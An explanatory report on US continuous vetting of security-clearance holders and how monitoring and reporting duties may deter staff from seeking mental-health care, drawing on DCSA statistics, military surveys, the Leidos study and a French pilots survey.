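# How continuous monitoring of staff affects trust, help-seeking and research culture

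## What is continuous personnel monitoring, and how could it change behaviour?

Continuous personnel monitoring is the ongoing checking of people an employer has already hired. The term covers two practices. Continuous vetting means automated, recurring checks of criminal, credit, travel and other records on people in positions of trust. Activity monitoring means recording what staff do at work, including their logins, the files they open, their messages and their movements through a building. Employers use both to reduce insider risk, the risk that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks or sabotages, whether intentionally, under pressure or through carelessness.

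Continuous monitoring may have a chilling effect, in which people avoid conduct that the rules permit because they fear how others will judge it. An engineer with a clearance might put off seeing a therapist, or keep quiet about a debt until it is unmanageable. If that happens often, monitoring works against its own purpose, since untreated illness and hidden debt are among the things that security offices worry about. How often it happens depends on details that are easy to get wrong, such as which records the employer searches and who learns the result. The US security-clearance system is a good place to check those details because the government publishes its rules and some of its figures.

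### From enrolment to decision

A security clearance is a government decision that a person may have access to classified information. Investigators used to repeat each clearance holder's background investigation every five or ten years, a practice known as periodic reinvestigation. Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform programme that began in 2018, replaces these repeat investigations with continuous vetting. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does most of the work, and reports on its *Personnel Vetting* page that it conducts 95 per cent of federal background investigations.

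The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and the federal personnel office jointly set the rules. ODNI's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards*, which both offices signed in July 2024, require an agency to enrol each person as soon as it has made a favourable decision about them, and to keep them enrolled for as long as they work for it. The person has already consented in the clearance paperwork.

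Software then searches outside databases. ODNI's *SORN NCSC 03*, the privacy notice for its record-checking system, lists financial, law-enforcement, credit, terrorism, foreign-travel and commercial databases. DCSA's list is much the same, and neither includes medical records. The checks are not strictly continuous. According to the trade guide *Everything You Need to Know About Continuous Vetting*, some are subscriptions, while others run at set intervals or after a particular event. One of the quickest feeds is Rap Back, an FBI service that keeps a person's fingerprints on file and sends a notice in real time when their criminal record changes. DCSA (2026) announced in February that it was extending the service to more contractor staff.

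When a result crosses a set threshold, DCSA's system generates an alert. An analyst then checks whether the record belongs to the right person, whether it meets the threshold, and whether the government already had the information. If the alert is valid, investigators and adjudicators (the officials who make clearance decisions) gather the facts, which may mean contacting the person. According to DCSA's *Continuous Vetting*, the aim is to deal with problems before they grow, either by working with the person or, in some cases, by suspending or revoking the clearance.

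The final decision uses the same test as the original one. ODNI's *SEAD 4*, a directive in force since June 2017, lays down a single set of criteria for initial and continued eligibility. These are the 13 adjudicative guidelines, lettered A to M:

- A, allegiance to the United States
- B, foreign influence
- C, foreign preference
- D, sexual behaviour
- E, personal conduct
- F, financial considerations
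- G, alcohol consumption
- H, drug involvement and substance misuse
- I, psychological conditions
- J, criminal conduct
- K, handling protected information
- L, outside activities
- M, use of information technology

Each guideline describes a concern, the circumstances that may raise it and the conditions that may mitigate it. Very few facts disqualify anyone automatically. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions*, a RAND guide for applicants, that adjudicators weigh the whole person, including how recent and serious the conduct was and whether the person has recovered from it.

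Someone who faces an unfavourable decision has a right to contest it. For contractors, the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals reviews the written case, called a statement of reasons, before the government can deny or revoke a clearance. Its director told a government and industry committee in March 2026 that his office had reviewed 1,024 of these statements over the past year and rejected 90 as factually or legally inaccurate. He also said that 98 per cent of all applications and reinvestigations end favourably (Information Security Oversight Office, *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee Meeting Minutes*, 2026).

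### The end of the periodic reinvestigation

DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026), guidance dated 22 April, ended periodic reinvestigations for contractor staff. Instead, they must all submit an updated questionnaire every five years, whatever their level of eligibility. The form is either the SF-86 or the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire (PVQ) that is replacing it. DCSA says that getting current information from the person makes record checks more effective and saves investigators from having to find people. It acknowledges that five years is more frequent than before. Someone previously on a ten-year cycle may therefore see fewer investigators but must answer the personal questions twice as often.

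The trade article *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* notes that the April guidance does not cover federal civilians, the military or intelligence staff. But these groups are moving in the same direction. The Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of the reform, reports in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) that DCSA retired its reinvestigation products at the end of June, with only a few exceptions. Agencies scheduled 7,716 reinvestigations in the second quarter of fiscal 2025 and 73 in the third quarter of fiscal 2026. The Department of Energy keeps reinvestigation only for alerts or self-reports that it cannot resolve any other way.

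The replacement is unfinished. About 78 per cent of the workforce that the council tracks is in continuous vetting, but the figure is only 54 per cent for people in "public trust" jobs that carry no national-security duties. The council rated its own progress on managing risk "Poor" because improvements to continuous vetting are behind schedule.

### Record checks, self-reporting and activity monitoring

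An employer can learn about its staff through three separate channels, and the evidence on one is often poor evidence about another.

After a person enrols, record checks require nothing more from them. The checks detect only events that are recorded in a database.

Self-reporting is a vetted person's duty to tell the security office about specified events in their life. ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3* standardised the duties across government from June 2017, before continuous vetting was fully rolled out. Under the 2024 standards, the usual deadline is three business days. For people in sensitive positions, ODNI lists arrests, drug use, voluntary counselling for drinking or drug use, bankruptcy, debts more than 120 days overdue, contacts with foreign nationals and changes in relationship status, among many other events. The list for psychological health is narrower and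 covers court orders, hospital care and a few diagnoses. Agencies may add to this minimum. For example, the Department of Defense's *Implementation of Security Executive Agent Directive 3* has further provisions on mental-health treatment and counselling, and DCSA's *Report a Security Change, Concern, or Threat* extends the financial items to eviction and being unable to meet financial obligations.

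Everyone in the vetted workforce must also report colleagues who show signs of excessive debt, alcohol abuse or criminal conduct. They must report a colleague's suspected mental-health problems where there is reason to believe that these could endanger others or affect the protection of classified information.

Activity monitoring covers conduct at work rather than private life, and a different part of the organisation runs it, usually an insider-threat programme. DCSA treats insider-threat analysis and continuous vetting as separate operations, but the 2024 standards direct agencies to share relevant insider-threat indicators with vetting staff and to enter them in the person's vetting record.

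The table shows how differently the channels treat some ordinary and unusual events in the life of someone in a sensitive position. The self-reporting column follows ODNI's minimum list.

| Event | Record checks | Self-reporting | Activity monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling for grief or stress | No | Not in the federal minimum | Only by accident, e.g. through a work message |
| Voluntary counselling for drinking | No | Yes | Only by accident |
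| Hospital admission for a mental-health condition | No | Yes | No |
| Debt more than 120 days overdue | Usually, through credit data | Yes | No |
| Arrest | Yes | Yes | No |
| Opening protected files without authorisation | No | Yes | Yes |

### The case for checking after hiring

A background investigation covers someone's life only up to the day it closes. The file won't show if they later divorce, start drinking, lose money, get arrested or attract the interest of a foreign government. When the next investigation is five or ten years away, a serious event could go unnoticed for most of that time unless the person or a colleague reports it. Military Times' *All DoD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting* (2021) reports an example that DCSA's director gave journalists that year, in which an alert flagged an employee's fugitive warrant for attempted murder and assault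 five and a half years before their next reinvestigation was due.

A single case is weak evidence, but the totals support the same conclusion. DCSA received about 190,000 alerts in fiscal 2022, according to ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with clearances, and about 110,000 of them concerned matters the government had not known about. Criminal and financial issues were the most common subjects of valid alerts. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* gives a more recent rate of about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every hundred people enrolled, or four to five a year.

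These figures count detections rather than harm prevented, and most detections are minor. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in a single quarter of 2026, and classed 92 per cent as low risk and 2 per cent as high. The total is so large that the department presumably counts alerts differently from DCSA. GAO, the congressional audit office, also examined clearance data from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 and found 86 per cent of the continuous-vetting data inaccurate or incomplete. Still, the high-risk alerts alone are enough to support the security case, because 2 per cent of 500,000 is about 10,000 in three months, and a check every five or ten years could have found many of them late.

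The total of 110,000 unreported matters does not separate fear from other reasons for not reporting. Some people were no doubt hiding something, but others may not have realised that the event was reportable, or the alert may have arrived before their report did.

### A simple model of the decision to seek help

Nobody in distress sits down and does a sum. Even so, a small formula helps to keep the arguments apart. A person seeks help when

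*B* > *p* × *L* + *S*

Here *B* is the benefit a person expects from help, *p* is their estimate of the chance that seeking it will bring a career penalty, *L* is the size of that penalty, and *S* is the stigma, meaning shame and the lowered opinion of others. In an invented example, someone values treatment at 10, the loss of their career at 200 and the stigma at 3. If they put the chance of losing their career at 4 per cent, the expected penalty and stigma total 8 + 3 = 11, and they stay away. If they put it at 1 per cent, the total is 2 + 3 = 5, and they seek treatment. When someone's livelihood depends on a clearance, *L* is so large that small errors in *p* can change the decision. The 98 per cent approval figure does not establish what *p* should be, because it includes people who had nothing to report.

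Monitoring raises *p* most directly when the help itself must be reported. A person in a sensitive position who chooses to get counselling for drinking knows that the security office must be told within days. The federal minimum rules don't require grief counselling to be reported, and the record checks don't draw on any medical database, so automated vetting should leave the true risk roughly unchanged. The perceived risk may still rise if people hear "continuous" and imagine someone reading their medical file.

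Employees who confide in a colleague about drink or debt are also telling someone with a duty to report it. The 2024 standards include employee assistance programmes, the counselling services that employers offer their staff, among the offices that should work together to detect risks. Agencies may share only what the law allows, which may well protect counselling notes, but an employee who read the list might understandably hesitate to seek counselling.

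The penalty *L* includes losses well short of revocation. According to Jamison, a security executive at the contractor MANTECH told the industry committee in September 2026 that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new positions or programmes. The number of alerts awaiting further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). Formal penalties for misconduct may grow as well. Pedersen (2026) argues in *Agencies have a new question to answer about employee misconduct* that new federal rules could give agencies another way to act on what continuous vetting finds, though this would threaten people who have done something wrong rather than those who want care.

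Continuous monitoring also changes when the security office learns of a problem. On a ten-year cycle, someone could fall into debt and recover before any investigator asked, and could then explain how they had resolved it. They had reporting duties in those years too, but a failure to report was less likely to be discovered. With alerts and a three-day deadline, the office tends to hear of the problem near its worst point, before the person can show any recovery.

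The same machinery can also push people towards help. The inequality above treats silence as free, and under continuous vetting it is not. Let *q* be the perceived chance that the problem comes out anyway if the person does nothing, and *K* the penalty if it does. The condition becomes

*B* + *q* × *K* > *p* × *L* + *S*

Record checks raise *q*. If being found out also does a person more harm than admitting a problem early, so that *K* is larger than *L*, they are better off coming forward. The written rules generally favour disclosure. According to Walsh and colleagues, adjudicators may count voluntary disclosure in a person's favour and see seeking treatment as a sign of good judgement, while hiding a problem can raise more concern than addressing it. Early disclosure also gives the agency a chance to offer assistance, which adds to *B*. When the Defense Department's version went live,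 an official urged staff to report trouble themselves, saying in MeriTalk's *DoD Personnel Now Receiving Continuous Security Vetting* that "we prefer to have already known about the incident" before an alert.

The strength of this effect should depend on the problem. A debt that goes unpaid for months will probably reach a credit file, so *q* is high and staying silent delays discovery only a little. Depression doesn't appear in the databases that the government searches unless it leads to something else, such as an arrest or a default, so *q* stays low and the extra reason to come forward is weak. If people behave roughly as the model describes, and believe the promise of leniency, continuous vetting should encourage them to disclose money problems more than it encourages them to seek mental-health care. Any deterrent to such care should come mainly from reporting duties and from mistaken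 beliefs about what the government searches, and much less from the record checks.

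## Do people with clearances avoid mental-health care, and is their fear justified?

In surveys and interviews, some applicants and clearance holders say they have gone without treatment to avoid being denied a clearance or losing one, although nobody has measured how common this is among people who already hold one. Whether their fear is justified depends on what they fear. US records show that very few people lose a clearance over a psychological condition. But reporting a condition can also lead to months of waiting, questions to a therapist or a temporary loss of access to classified work, and the government publishes no comparable figures on how often these happen.

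### The Leidos survey

The most direct evidence comes from a study by Leidos (2023), a defence contractor that relies on cleared staff. According to Edwards in *Leidos Releases Study on Mental Health Stigma, Mistrust in Security Clearance Process*, Leidos surveyed 300 Americans aged 18 to 45 who were interested in applying for a cleared job within three years. The survey ran online between 31 March and 13 April 2023. Leidos also interviewed 16 current and former clearance holders, from junior staff to senior executives.

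Leidos reports in Defense One's *Get mental health stigmas out of the clearance process* that 15 per cent of the 300 applicants surveyed, about 45 people, said they had avoided treatment for conditions such as depression or anxiety because they worried about having to report it. Even if the sample were random, the margin of error would be roughly four percentage points either way. The share is probably higher among applicants who needed treatment, since the 15 per cent is based on everyone surveyed. If a third of the 300 had wanted care at some point, for example, 45 people would be nearly half of them.

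Yet 89 per cent of the same applicants (92 per cent according to Federal News Network) said they were comfortable disclosing their mental-health history in a background investigation. The two results are compatible, because someone can be willing to tell an investigator about therapy and still be unsure how the investigator will judge it. Sixty-three per cent were somewhat or very concerned about how their history could affect the investigation, and 48 per cent thought that current mental-health problems would hurt an applicant's chances, compared with 33 per cent for foreign citizenship at birth.

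Mistrust of the clearance process seems to be a bigger problem than shame. Eighty per cent of respondents thought that seeking care should count in an applicant's favour. The clearance form may be partly to blame for the mistrust. According to FEDagent's *Stigmas Still Exist Around Mental Health and Security Clearance Process*, the SF-86 places its mental-health questions next to those on criminal history and drug use, and respondents took this to mean that officials would treat the answers alike.

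The survey is weaker evidence about people who already have clearances, because the applicants were not yet under continuous vetting. Leidos also did not survey people who had already ruled out cleared work because of their health, so the 15 per cent could understate the problem. Some of the clearance holders Leidos interviewed said they had avoided help for fear of the consequences, but 16 interviews are too few to estimate how common this is. SIGNAL Media's *Obtaining Mental Health Clearance* adds that Leidos did not break its data down by agency or service, so the results can't show whether the fear is greater at some employers than at others.

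### Surveys of military personnel

Surveys of the armed forces have much larger samples, but their questions are usually about harm to a career in general. For a soldier, that could mean a lost promotion, a missed deployment or a medical discharge as well as a lost clearance.

RAND's 2008 study of troops returning from Iraq and Afghanistan is a useful exception. Tanielian and Jaycox, in *Invisible Wounds of War*, treated the clearance as a separate reason for not seeking care. The Austin Chronicle's *Traumatic Combat Experiences* lists the five most common reasons that soldiers gave:

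- Medication might have too many side effects (45 per cent).
- It could harm my career (44 per cent).
- I could be denied a security clearance (44 per cent).
- Family or friends would be more helpful than a professional (39 per cent).
- Co-workers would have less confidence in me (38 per cent).

As many soldiers therefore feared for their clearance as for their career in general, and slightly fewer worried about colleagues. The figures show what soldiers believed could happen, but not how many avoided care because of it. They also date from well before continuous vetting.

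Later US surveys found that the broader fear was about as common. GAO (2016) analysed a Defense Department survey in which about 37 per cent of active-duty personnel in 2011, and 39 per cent of reservists, thought that seeking mental-health care through the military would probably or definitely damage a person's career. A follow-up survey in 2015 showed little change, according to a GAO analyst cited in Medical Xpress' *Pentagon perpetuates stigma of mental health counseling, study says* (2016).

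GAO also held 26 focus groups with service members and with civilian employees who had deployed or were about to, and stigma came up in all of them. At one installation, the only way to the mental-health clinic was a lift that people called the "elevator of shame". An Air Force spokesman told Medical Xpress that such problems can lead people to pay for their own counselling to keep it "off the books". These people have still sought help, so a survey that counts only military clinics would overstate how many go untreated. GAO found little information on what the department's deployed civilians thought, although they are more like most cleared office workers than soldiers are.

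The Defense Department's personnel-security research centre used survey answers from 14,088 active-duty members to study those who had thought about or attempted suicide since joining (Ho, Hesse and colleagues, 2018, *Mental Health and Help-Seeking in the U.S. Military*). Of that group, 43.3 per cent had not sought help. Members who worried more about how treatment would affect their careers were less likely to have spoken to anyone, as were men and officers.

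Fear may still explain only part of why these people sought no help. About 70 per cent of those who sought none had never considered talking to anyone. The rest, about 13 per cent of everyone with a history of suicidal thoughts or attempts, had considered it but decided against it. Fear of a career penalty explains that decision better than it explains never considering help at all, though some people may have internalised the fear so thoroughly that seeking help never occurred to them.

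### Fear for the clearance and ordinary stigma

The government can rewrite clearance rules, but it can't easily change what a soldier's friends think of therapy, so it matters how much of the reluctance comes from the rules and how much from stigma. In the model from the previous section, the clearance affects the expected penalty, *p* × *L*, while shame and colleagues' opinions are part of the stigma term, *S*.

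Clearances may not explain every untreated case, because many people with a mental illness go untreated even where no clearance is at stake. RAND found that roughly half of the returning troops who needed treatment for post-traumatic stress or depression sought it. Among all US adults with a mental illness, just over half receive treatment, according to the national figures in DCSA's *Behavioral mental health treatment not an automatic disqualifier for security clearance* (2025). The two groups differ in age, sex, diagnosis and access to free care, so the similarity doesn't prove that military careers have no effect.

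British evidence distinguishes the reasons for avoiding care in more detail. In *The stigma of mental health problems and other barriers to care* (2011), Iversen, van Staden and colleagues interviewed 821 current and former members of the UK armed forces by telephone in 2006 and 2007, asking how far various concerns might affect a decision to seek help. About 73 per cent agreed that members of their unit might have less confidence in them, 47 per cent that it would harm their career, and 14 per cent that the visit would not stay confidential. These percentages are somewhat high because the researchers left out anyone who neither agreed nor disagreed.

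British troops feared for their careers about as often as American troops did, even though the UK has a different vetting system, so US clearance rules can't be the whole cause of the fear. Even among British veterans, 38 per cent thought that seeking care would harm their career.

Iversen and colleagues also compared people with symptoms of post-traumatic stress with people with no diagnosis. Those with symptoms were far more likely to say that seeking help would be too embarrassing (70 per cent against 34). They were only somewhat more likely to expect career harm (58 per cent against 45), and that gap could easily be due to chance.

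Fear of career damage and fear of social rejection can be hard to separate in practice. In *Barriers and facilitators for treatment-seeking for mental health conditions and substance misuse*, Bogaers, Geuze and colleagues (2020) ran eight focus groups in the Dutch military with 30 soldiers and 16 mental-health professionals. Participants named career damage, social rejection and doubts about confidentiality as separate barriers, but explained that a breach of confidentiality could lead to either of the other two. Dutch military clinicians do not report a soldier's treatment or diagnosis to the supervisor, but soldiers still worried about who might see them in the waiting room.

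The Dutch groups also described people getting help for one problem while hiding another. A soldier in treatment for post-traumatic stress kept his addiction secret because he thought he would lose his job if he admitted it. Participants with mental-health conditions valued clinicians who knew military life, whereas those with substance problems preferred to get help outside the military because they feared the consequences. Surveys that ask only whether someone has "sought care" would miss such concealment, since this soldier would answer yes.

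Mistaken beliefs about the rules are easier to isolate than shame, and they are widespread. In a government webinar in January 2022, DCSA asked the audience whether some psychological conditions automatically disqualify a person from holding a clearance. Three-quarters wrongly said yes. DCSA's account does not give the number of voters. Another question in the poll was about what to do when "a covered individual reports to you", so the audience probably included many security managers. If so, the error was common among the people a worried employee might ask for advice.

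### How often people lose a clearance

DCSA has tried to dispel the fear with statistics. Its fact sheet for clearance holders, *Fighting Mental Health Stigma* (2024), covers 7,707,459 adjudicative actions (decisions and other case closures) from 2012 to 2023. Psychological issues arose in 142,336 of them, and the table shows how often those cases ended badly.

| Adverse outcome, 2012–2023 | Number | Share of all actions | Share of cases with psychological issues |
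|---|---|---|---|
| On psychological grounds alone | 178 | 0.002% | 0.13% |
| On psychological and other grounds | 1,165 | 0.015% | 0.82% |

The last column is closer to the risk that someone deciding whether to see a psychiatrist wants to know. The chance of an adverse outcome there is about 1 in 800 on psychological grounds alone, and about 1 in 106 when both rows are added together. Officials usually quote the share of all actions, which is the wrong figure for this decision because 98 per cent of those actions involved no psychological issue. The combined risk is about 54 times that share, but still below 1 per cent.

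Even the last column doesn't measure the risk of seeking care. Many of the 1,165 cases would have ended in the loss of a clearance anyway, because of debts, drinking or crime. DCSA's chief psychologist, Michael Priester, has said that such cases sometimes cited as many as six guidelines. The 142,336 cases presumably range from brief, well-managed episodes to severe illness, so the average overstates the risk for most people and understates it for a few. The figures also count actions rather than people, and someone with a long career and a recurring condition may go through several reviews, each carrying some risk.

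DCSA's records also leave out people who avoid doctors and keep quiet about their conditions. If the people with the most worrying conditions are the most likely to do this, DCSA sees a healthier group than really exists, and its low rate would be partly a result of the fear that the rate is meant to dispel. The size of this effect depends on how many people hide their conditions, which nobody knows.

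DCSA adds that no one lost a clearance solely for seeking care. This claim is reassuring but narrow. Guideline I covers psychological conditions and behaviour that may impair judgement or reliability, so an adjudicator would have no reason to cite treatment itself as grounds. A nervous employee is more likely to worry that treatment will reveal a condition the office would not otherwise have discovered. To address that worry, DCSA would need to compare treated and untreated people with the same condition, and it has published no such comparison.

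DCSA's description of the adverse cases favours seeking treatment, since the usual problem was that people ignored medical advice or did not seek care when they clearly needed it. Priester said that a lack of candour about a known condition caused much more concern than the condition itself, and often led to a finding under the personal conduct guideline. So when someone hides a diagnosis out of fear and loses their clearance for lying, the record may show dishonesty as well as illness, or dishonesty alone.

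Psychological conditions are also a less common ground for losing a clearance than money or drugs. Military Times analysed military cases from fiscal 2019 to 2023 and found that financial considerations were the most cited of the 13 guidelines every year. Psychological conditions ranked seventh or eighth, which is still near the middle of the list.

### Has the risk risen?

Adverse decisions on psychological grounds alone appear to have become much more common. DCSA has published three overlapping counts, each starting in 2012.

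| Period | All actions | Cases with psychological issues | Adverse, psychological and other grounds | Adverse, psychological grounds alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2018 | 2,361,717 | 46,985 | 380 | 12 |
| 2012–2020 | 5.4 million | 97,000 | No figure | 62 |
| 2012–2023 | 7,707,459 | 142,336 | 1,165 | 178 |

Subtracting the count to 2020 from the count to 2023 leaves 116 psychological-only outcomes among about 45,000 cases with psychological issues. That is 0.26 per cent, compared with 0.06 per cent up to 2020, so the risk quadrupled if the figures are taken literally.

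Some or all of the increase from 62 to 178 may come from a change of definition. DCSA described the 62 cases in the count to 2020 as ones it "denied or revoked". Its 2025 article describes the 178 in the count to 2023 as people who received "a statement of reasons/letter of determination". A statement of reasons comes before the final decision, and the recipient can contest it and win. DCSA may have included these statements only in the later count.

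DCSA's totals don't fit together well either. They imply about 3 million actions in the two years after 2018, more than in the whole preceding period. The earliest count, in DCSA's *Mental Health and Security Clearances* (2020), includes "loss of jurisdiction", when a case closes because the person no longer falls under the agency's authority, for example after leaving the job. The later publications do not say whether they count the same types of action.

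Combined-grounds cases made up 0.81 per cent of cases with psychological issues in the count to 2018 and 0.82 per cent in the count to 2023. If adjudicators had become much harsher about mental health, this rate should have risen too, since it is based on far larger numbers. The most likely explanation for the jump from 62 to 178 is that DCSA changed how it counts or classifies cases, although a small real increase is possible.

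Of 85,000 denials and revocations between 2006 and 2012, 145 were for mental-health reasons, according to Carrie Kennedy, a Navy captain who directed a military centre for psychological health. That is about 24 a year, compared with two a year in DCSA's count to 2018. The gap seems more likely to reflect different definitions of a "mental-health reason" than a system that became far more lenient in 2012.

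People who repeat these statistics often make them sound more reassuring than they are. Defense One (2022) wrote that mental health was a factor in 0.00115 per cent of all denials and revocations. That is actually the share of all 5.4 million actions, nearly all of which had nothing to do with a denial. According to Kennedy's figures, the share of denials and revocations was 0.17 per cent for 2006 to 2012, roughly 150 times as high. A 2020 DCSA fact sheet errs in the opposite direction, giving 12 out of 2,361,717 as 0.00507 per cent, which is ten times too high.

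### Costs short of losing a clearance

Clearance holders who seek mental-health treatment can have a miserable year even if they keep their clearance. In an anonymous post on a ClearanceJobs forum, *Before you seek any treatment for mental health read this*, an intelligence employee describes seeking treatment for depression after mandatory training had encouraged it, then spending a year without access to classified information while waiting for a decision. The employee had no useful work to do and had to justify the illness, but expected a favorable decision in the end.

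This is a single unverified account, so it cannot establish how often such things happen. It does show how official statistics can miss an adverse experience. If the employee wins, the case is counted as a favourable decision, provided the statistics cover the employee's agency. DCSA's figures on denials and revocations do not include suspensions, delays, reassignments or missed promotions in the meantime.

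The inquiry itself can deter people from seeking care. In their RAND guide, Walsh and colleagues reassure applicants that investigators have no unrestricted access to medical records and typically ask a clinician only to confirm that the person is stable and reliable. According to DCSA's 2024 fact sheet, however, investigators may request a summary or hard copies of a person's medical records, and some people may have to see a government-approved evaluator. Kennedy explains that such an evaluation involves no traditional doctor–patient relationship, because its purpose is to answer a national security question. She thought people might avoid necessary care to escape this level of scrutiny.

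An investigator who replied to the forum post had also gone without treatment because of the "hassle" it would bring to their own clearance. This is another anecdote, but the investigator knew the process from working in it and was not worried about revocation, so better publicity for DCSA's denial rates would not have changed that decision.

The denial figures also leave out people who give up. An applicant who withdraws after a request for psychiatric records has not been denied. Depending on how DCSA closes the file, the case may even add to the total number of actions and make the denial rate look lower. People who never apply don't appear in the figures at all.

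Finally, the count doesn't cover the whole government. DCSA investigates most cases, but Walsh and colleagues note that an adjudicator in the sponsoring agency makes the final decision, and that some agencies also require a psychological evaluation or a polygraph. DCSA's figures come from its own adjudicators, who mainly decide Defense Department cases, so the figures can't show how an intelligence agency that decides its own cases treats a report of depression.

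These lesser harms could easily outweigh the risk of revocation. In the previous section's invented example, treatment has a benefit of 10, losing a career a harm of 200 and stigma a harm of 3. With a 0.94 per cent chance of losing the career, the expected harm from seeking help is about 1.9 + 3 = 4.9, so treatment is well worth it. A one-in-five chance of a long delay, which the person rates as a harm of 30, would add 6. The total would then be 10.9, and the same person would stay away. Without data on delays, nobody can tell which version is closer to the truth.

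### The dispute over the "myth"

Officials generally present the fear as a misunderstanding. Priester told Military Times that it was "a pervasive myth". Federal News Network covered an Intelligence and National Security Alliance event where Mark Frownfelter, a senior official in the office that oversees clearance policy, acknowledged that the form's section on psychological health has an "intimidation factor". But he said that only "very, very egregious conditions" can prevent someone from getting a clearance, and that depression and anxiety do not reach that level.

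Their best argument is that going without treatment can lead to problems that threaten a clearance. Priester describes someone with untreated bipolar disorder who spends wildly during a manic episode and ends up with a financial problem the security office can't ignore, and a depressed employee who drinks instead of seeing a doctor and is caught driving drunk. In both cases, early treatment would have raised few or no concerns. The argument is sound, though limited, and it means that even someone who cares only about their clearance may be better off seeking help.

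The official reassurance covers ordinary counselling better than it covers crisis care. *Get the Facts About Mental Health and Security Clearances*, from the Department of War (the current name of the Defense Department), says that seeking support poses no risk to a clearance "but experiencing a mental health crisis could". Officials can truthfully say that people in ordinary counselling usually have nothing to report. But a person in crisis may need a hospital, and a psychiatric hospital stay is reportable. For the sickest people, the message is that they should have sought help earlier, which doesn't help someone who has to decide now whether to get it.

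Some of the government's own researchers have concluded that the fear has a real basis, at least in the military. Ho and colleagues analysed the survey and interviewed chaplains, security managers, clinicians and unit leaders. They found that career fears were the most significant barrier to seeking help and were "often a result of real career implications". They still recommended changing how service members perceive the policies rather than the policies themselves, since many exist for safety reasons. If the consequences are real, easing people's fears this way would leave them less well informed, unless they had overestimated the risk.

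Other reviews also suggest that poor communication is not the military's only failing. A 2014 RAND study identified 203 Pentagon policies that may contribute to stigma, Medical Xpress reports. According to *Study: Pentagon Fails To Persuade Troops To Seek Mental Healthcare Due To Stigma*, a digest of press coverage, GAO found policies on job assignments and security clearances that discriminated against people who had received care. Lobach, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *Alcohol Use and Operational Readiness in the U.S. Active-duty Military*, cite a systematic review in which personnel who sought treatment were more likely to be discharged. They caution that this is only a correlation. People who seek treatment are on average sicker, and their illness might have ended their careers anyway.

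Even experts who accept the official statistics advise some caution. Daniel Meyer, a lawyer who specialises in clearance cases, told Military Times that most psychological concerns can be mitigated, and that honesty and following a treatment plan are what count. He still recommended that military clearance holders in treatment get an assessment from an outside clinician and keep their own files, because "government doctors work for the government".

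Officials are right that someone who sees a counsellor about grief, anxiety or a failing marriage is very unlikely to lose a clearance because of it. This is the fear people voice most often, and it keeps some of them from care. But other fears have some basis. Soldiers have some reason to fear for their careers even if they keep their clearance, and people with reportable conditions have reason to expect questions and perhaps a long wait. A revocation rate of 0.002 per cent will not do much to reassure an employee who has watched a colleague go through that.

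### Before and after continuous vetting

No published study appears to compare the same people's use of mental-health care before and after they entered continuous vetting. The large military surveys described above collected their data in 2016 or earlier, but the Defense Department finished enrolling its clearance holders in 2021. Leidos surveyed people who had not yet applied for a clearance, so its findings may reflect how the clearance form deters applicants, but they can't show whether constant record checks deter employees.

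More recent work hasn't filled the gap. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues (2026), in *Insights and Tools to Improve the Applicant Experience*, note that applicants with mental-health conditions may avoid disclosing them for fear of bias. Their study focused on people being vetted for the first time and drew on earlier RAND research, four interviews with government specialists and three listening sessions with industry. The researchers stress that the interview sample was small.

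Advocates have claimed benefits that are as untested as the harms. A group of current and retired officials convened by Leidos recommended moving further towards continuous evaluation, arguing that agencies could then offer support before a problem grew. Priester has made the same case for continuous vetting. This could well be true of problems that appear in the records, such as an arrest for drink-driving. The argument is less convincing for depression, which the record checks seldom pick up.

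Agencies could test both claims because they have enrolled people in monitoring at different times, and many staff in public-trust jobs are still waiting. Researchers could check whether visits to therapists fall when a group is enrolled and hold steady among those not yet enrolled. Neither the record checks nor the federal minimum reporting rules cover ordinary counselling, so a drop after enrolment would be good evidence that people are deterred by what they believe about monitoring rather than by what it actually detects.

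## What do pilots, doctors and nuclear-weapons staff show about disclosure?

Many pilots and doctors say that fear for their licences makes them reluctant to reveal a mental-health problem or seek treatment for one. Soldiers report more symptoms on anonymous forms. Showing that people in these jobs go untreated is harder, because some who hide a condition from their employer or regulator see a therapist privately. A security office would not learn about the people in private treatment or those who go untreated, but the first group is at least getting help.

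### Pilots

Airline pilots must renew a medical certificate every year, and only an approved aviation medical examiner can issue it. In Europe, anxiety and depressive disorders are grounds for suspending the certificate, so reporting one can stop a pilot from working. *Mental health of airline pilots in France* (Percheron, Prouvost-Keller and colleagues, 2025) reports an anonymous online survey of members of France's main pilots' union, carried out in autumn 2022. Of 1,220 pilots, 28.3 per cent did not want to tell their examiner about psychological symptoms for fear of losing the certificate. If a procedure guaranteed that their careers would not suffer, 54.0 per cent said they would report their symptoms.

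Both figures are too low for the pilots who answered, because they also count those who skipped the question. Without the 248 who skipped the question about fear, the 28.3 per cent rises to 36, and without the 373 who skipped the one about protected careers, the 54.0 per cent rises to 78. The other 22 per cent would stay silent even if their careers were protected, so they either have other reasons or would not trust the guarantee. Judging from the union's share of French pilots, only about one in five of its members took part, and those with strong feelings about the medical examination may have been more likely to reply.

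Pilots with something to report were the most reluctant to disclose it. Of those who answered, 68 per cent of pilots whose scores indicated an anxiety disorder did not want to tell their examiner, compared with 27 per cent of those without anxiety symptoms. The link held when the researchers allowed for sex, fatigue, working hours and several other factors. Anxious pilots may expect the worst from an examiner, or hiding symptoms may make pilots anxious. Either way, an examination that relies on self-report works least well for pilots with anxiety, who need it most.

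In the previous year, 114 French pilots had consulted a psychiatrist or psychologist, while 21 had gone to an occupational physician or their examiner. Fear may not explain the whole gap, since an examiner isn't an obvious person to ask for therapy.

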